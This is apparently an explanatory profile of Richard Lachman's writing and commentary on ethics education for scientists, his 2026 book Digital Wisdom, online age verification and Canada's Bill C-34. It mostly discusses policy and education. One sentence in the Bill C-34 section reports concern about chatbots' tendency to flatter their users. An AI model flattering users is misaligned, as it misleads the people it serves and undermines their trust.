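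The World Economic Forum republished the same essay under a more alarming title, *Why scientists need arts training for the safety of society*. It filed the essay under nuclear security, although Lachman mentions the atomic bomb only as a comparison. The Forum attributes the views to Lachman alone, so republishing the essay wasn't an endorsement.

Lachman doesn't appear to have written another essay of this kind since. His later public comments come mostly from broadcast interviews, starting with one in October 2025, and from his 2026 book.

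### The case for teaching scientists the arts

Lachman starts with C.P. Snow, a British physicist and novelist who in 1959 described scientists and literary people as two groups that sneered at each other. Lachman thinks the divide has since deepened and that both groups now face populist distrust of intellectuals. He asks how universities can train scientists to engage with society rather than just serve economic growth.

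The essay grew partly out of a discussion at the Fields Institute in Toronto about what the A stands for in STEAM, which adds the arts to STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Lachman wants the arts, in which he includes the humanities, to help students decide which problems are worth working on, whereas a common argument for STEAM is that art makes scientists more creative. In a parody of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, he imagines the best minds of a generation devoted to high-speed trading and drone-delivered burritos. He points out that an engineer could spend a whole career on advertising software that reaches millions of people without addressing the larger questions in their lives.

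Lachman's argument begins with technologies that raise questions technical skill can't settle. Software was influencing criminal sentences and hiring, but outsiders couldn't check it for racial bias or bad science because intellectual property law protected some systems and others were too complex for even their developers to interpret. Biologists were debating germ-line editing, which changes genes that a patient's descendants inherit, and gene drives, which spread an edited gene through a whole population much faster than evolution normally would. Geoengineering would alter the planet on a huge scale to counter climate change. Lachman regards the decision whether to go ahead with each of these technologies as an ethical one.

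Lachman wants the people who build these technologies to be involved in decisions about them, because they know things about them that nobody else does. He compares them to the scientists who organized after the invention of the atomic bomb. He argues that scientists should be able to discuss the social effects of their work credibly with everyone else, not that they should run policy. He says universities teach empathy, ethics and citizenship through the arts and humanities. He concludes that science and engineering degrees should include these subjects, that ethics should be taught throughout the curriculum, and that students should discuss whether some technologies ought to exist.

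Lachman credits creators with unique insight, but he also says that developers can't decode their deep learning systems. Both can be true, because a developer who can't explain one decision still knows what data the system learned from and what tests it passed. But a defendant knows things the programmer doesn't, such as which facts in the file are wrong. Lachman allows for this later in the essay, where he asks developers to work directly with the people their products affect.

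Lachman's argument is weakest where he implies, through a rhetorical question, that ethics teaching happens in arts faculties. Engineering faculties also teach professional ethics, and Canada's accreditation system expects them to. His own example of good practice is a crowdsourced list of computer science ethics courses compiled by Casey Fiesler, who works in a department of information science. The argument supports teaching ethics to scientists, but it doesn't show that an arts faculty has to teach it, or that an arts course such as painting would improve a student's judgement about gene drives.

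Lachman could reply that novels and history show how a decision looks to the people it affects, which a professional code rarely does. He would then have to defend particular courses, but he makes "no special claim to know the precise content of these classes", which he says universities must develop together. This makes the proposal hard to assess, because one compulsory lecture course and four years of ethics in every laboratory would differ greatly in cost and probably in effect.

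### Would the courses change anything?

Lachman cites medicine as a precedent for other sciences. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US government doctors observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Lachman says crises like this one helped start the fields of medical ethics and bioethics and promoted informed consent. Medical professionals now have to think about rights, representation and patients' voices as well as dosage, and he wants other scientists to do the same.

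But people can pass an ethics course without changing how they behave. Lachman cites no study of graduates' later conduct, and the list of courses shows only that universities teach the subject.

The history of Tuskegee partly supports this objection. The Nuremberg Code required voluntary consent from research subjects in 1947, yet the study went on for another 25 years. The reforms that followed its exposure also went well beyond teaching. The US Congress passed a law on research with human subjects in 1974, and review boards gained the power to stop a study before it began. Medical researchers therefore need a board's approval even if they have forgotten their ethics training, while most software developers face no similar check.

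Gene editing provides another awkward case. In November 2018, ten months after the essay, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had also co-written a set of ethical principles for this kind of work, so he clearly knew the ethical vocabulary. One scientist's conduct can't show that ethics teaching fails in general.

A course may help people notice problems even if it doesn't make them more virtuous. An engineer who has never heard of biased training data could unintentionally build a biased hiring tool, and a few weeks of teaching might prevent that. A university could test this by giving similar groups of students the same flawed project, some before the course and some after, and counting how many raised the flaw without prompting. Effects on careers would be much harder to measure, because students who choose a degree with a lot of ethics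 may already care more about the subject.

Employers' incentives are a bigger problem for Lachman's proposal. He accepts that graduates "understandably" pursue jobs at start-ups and in finance, and a humanities requirement doesn't change what those jobs pay. An employee may spot a problem, raise it, and lose the argument to a manager with a deadline. This conflict is familiar in AI ethics. *Jess Smith on Slowing Down and Teaching AI Ethics*, a Good Robot podcast interview with a doctoral researcher at the University of Colorado, covers the tension between Silicon Valley's speed and the slower pace of ethics work, as well as the design of computer science programmes. Lachman sees the tension too, and connects Snow's remark about the impatience of the scientific mind with the "bias to action" in start-up culture.

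In Lachman's defence, employees help to set a company's incentives, especially when their skills are scarce. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, so the protest affected Google more than the technology. Ethics education could produce more people willing to object, but their objections will have more effect where regulators, review boards or whistleblower laws support them. Lachman says little about any of these in his 2018 essay.

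### *Digital Wisdom*

Routledge published Lachman's *Digital Wisdom: Searching for Agency in the Age of AI* on 27 February 2026. The book has separate chapters on governments and industry. "Agency" in the subtitle means people's ability to make their own choices about technology and to change how companies build and use it. The subject goes back to Lachman's 1997 thesis, which left open how a program and its user should share control.

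Reviews and extracts are hard to find, so the main public sources on the book's content are its chapter titles and the publisher's description. The description probably reflects Lachman's views, since authors usually help write or approve such texts. But it is advertising copy, and it presents his conclusions without his reasoning or evidence.

*Digital Wisdom* has two parts, according to the publisher's listing. The first, "Our Digital Life", has eight chapters, which cover how software models the world and its users, then privacy, reputation, data, news, influence and trust in algorithms. The opening chapter is titled "The Lessons of Realtechnik", apparently a pun on *Realpolitik*, politics based on power and circumstances rather than ideals. The second part, "Our Digital Wisdom", covers what society, schools, governments and industry could do.

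According to the publisher, the discussion begins with what all the data about people is for. The privacy concern is that organizations now combine, share and act on data in ways that older laws and principles were not designed for. For example, a pharmacy receipt, a phone's location and a search history might each reveal very little, but a company that combines them could infer an illness that the person has told nobody about. Permission for each piece of data doesn't obviously cover the inference, and the person may never learn about it.

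The publisher is fairly careful about social media, writing that technology makes people "seem to be more divided than ever", with effects on politics, pastimes and personal connections. The "seem" is sensible, because researchers disagree about how much of the division social media causes. The publisher also says that technology can change people's minds for their benefit as well as to their detriment. An app that persuades someone to exercise is an example of the benefit. Influence is therefore not a problem in itself, and a better test of agency might be whether the user chose the goal and knows that the software is pursuing it.

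The book's description is aimed at readers as employees as well as users, since many of them work for the companies and governments that collect the data. Lachman's 2018 essay was similar in that he wanted scientists to take responsibility for what they make. In the book he spreads the responsibility more widely, so he at least recognizes that education can't do everything. The chapter titles don't show which laws or business practices he recommends, or whether he has an answer to the problem of incentives.

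The publisher calls digital wisdom "a mindset rather than a simple set of steps to follow". In a shorter description of Lachman's book, a bookseller promises "practical strategies". Both descriptions could be accurate, but emphasizing a mindset carries some risk. Someone who wisely refuses to install an app still can't stop a friend from uploading an address book that contains their number. If combined data is the main threat to privacy, individual good sense will offer limited protection, and readers will have to look mostly to the chapters on government and industry for solutions.

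The Big Story's *Weekend Listen*, a podcast episode about the costs of AI, describes the book as a guide for policy-makers, professionals, educators and "regular citizens". The hardback's list price in Australia is A$145, which suits university libraries better than individual readers, but there is also an e-book.

The author's note calls Lachman the "Academic Director" of Zone Learning, which supports the guess that he handles the academic side of the incubator network. Toronto Metropolitan University's page for its 2024 Creative AI symposium described him as director of the Flybits Lab for Creative AI. Flybits is a Toronto company whose software personalizes what banks offer their customers. Lachman therefore has a working connection to the kind of data use his book examines. This gives him useful experience, but readers may want to know about the connection when he discusses how companies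 should behave.

### Teenagers and age verification

Four months before the book came out, Lachman discussed AI and teenagers on BNN Bloomberg, a Canadian business channel. The headline of *Age verification is not effortless* attributes that phrase to him and adds that age verification "changes the relationship we have to the internet". The page has no transcript, only a one-sentence summary listing the topics as regulatory responsibilities for teenagers' use of AI and the ethics of AI more generally, so his reasons and any policy he recommended are unknown.

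OpenAI had introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and said it was building software to estimate users' ages. Lachman's remark could mean that he opposes age checks, or that he supports them but wants people to be realistic about their drawbacks.

A website can't identify children without checking adults too, and even a low error rate can affect many adults. If a service has ten million adult users and its check wrongly rejects 1% of them, 100,000 adults have to prove their age another way or leave.

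The effect on privacy depends on the method. Uploading a passport or driving licence is fairly reliable, but it gives a copy to the website or a contractor. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos from an outside firm whose work included handling appeals over age. Software that estimates age from a selfie doesn't need a name, but it is unreliable near the age limit, since many 15-year-olds look like 16-year-olds. A bank or government agency could instead tell the website only whether someone is old enough. This is the best option for privacy if the bank or agency can't see which website is asking. It still excludes people without the right documents, and many 16-year-olds have few.

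Kenneth Boyd, writing for the Prindle Institute in March 2026, asked whether verifying one's age online is much of an intrusion. It differs from showing identification to buy alcohol because a website can keep a record and connect it to everything the person reads or writes there, while a shop assistant glances at the card and forgets it. That would significantly change people's relationship to the internet, particularly for anyone who wants information about sexuality, illness or abuse without leaving their name. A system that reports only whether someone is old enough avoids most of this, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on which method a law allows.

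Canada took up the issue in Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would establish a Digital Safety Commission and require age verification for social media, with a minimum age of 16, according to The Lance's *16+ Ban for Social Media?*. Stan (2026) reports in *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots* that platforms could apply for an exemption by proving that they meet strong safety standards. The exemption is meant to make companies redesign their services rather than just lock children out. It might also reduce age checks, if exempt platforms could admit everyone. Stan warns that enforcement will be difficult, as Australia has found with its own ban.

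The bill would also give chatbot makers a duty to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada says the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants Ottawa to go further on chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. According to law professor Michael Geist's blog, the bill was still waiting for committee hearings in late 2026, after three days of debate in the House of Commons.

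Lachman gave the interview eight months before the government introduced the bill, so his remark can't be a comment on it. He doesn't appear to have publicly given an opinion on the bill since.

### Podcasts on the costs and dangers of AI

Lachman's other identifiable interviews were all for one podcast, In This Economy?!, which covers personal finance and the Canadian economy. The Big Story's episode about the costs of AI was a rebroadcast from that podcast. The publisher of *Digital Wisdom* calls him a "frequent media-commentator", which may well be true, since local radio and television interviews often leave no lasting record.

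In the April 2026 episode *Are we ready for the full integration of AI in social media?*, Eppel and Lachman (2026) discussed what the federal government could do about social media companies as they add AI to their platforms. Mike Eppel, the host, started from an Angus Reid survey in which most Canadians said they used social media but didn't enjoy it. The finding is relevant to Lachman's interest in agency. People may stay on a platform they dislike because their friends are there, so the freedom to leave is of little use to them unless others leave too. The episode's description doesn't include what Lachman recommended.

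For one podcast episode, co-host Kris McCusker asked whether AI is worth its financial and other costs. According to the show notes, most people, including the politicians who have to regulate it, don't understand the technology. Lachman had briefly suggested a remedy in a 2018 essay, where he wrote that citizens without a scientific education might need basic numeracy, statistics and scientific literacy, though most of the essay was about what scientists lack.

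The most recent episode, "The Age of AI Doomerism", came out in late September 2026. Employees of leading AI companies had warned that AI was already a great threat to humanity, and the heads of some of those companies had asked the US government to regulate them. Eppel asked Lachman how valid these concerns were and what, if anything, anyone could do about them.

The podcast's summary leaves out his answers, and Lachman doesn't seem to have published an essay on catastrophic risk from AI. In 2018 he compared new technologies, including software, biotechnology and geoengineering, to "several simultaneous Manhattan Projects", but the AI harms he named were bias and a lack of scrutiny. The episode's title includes "doomerism", usually a dismissive word for fears about AI, but this isn't evidence that Lachman dismisses them.
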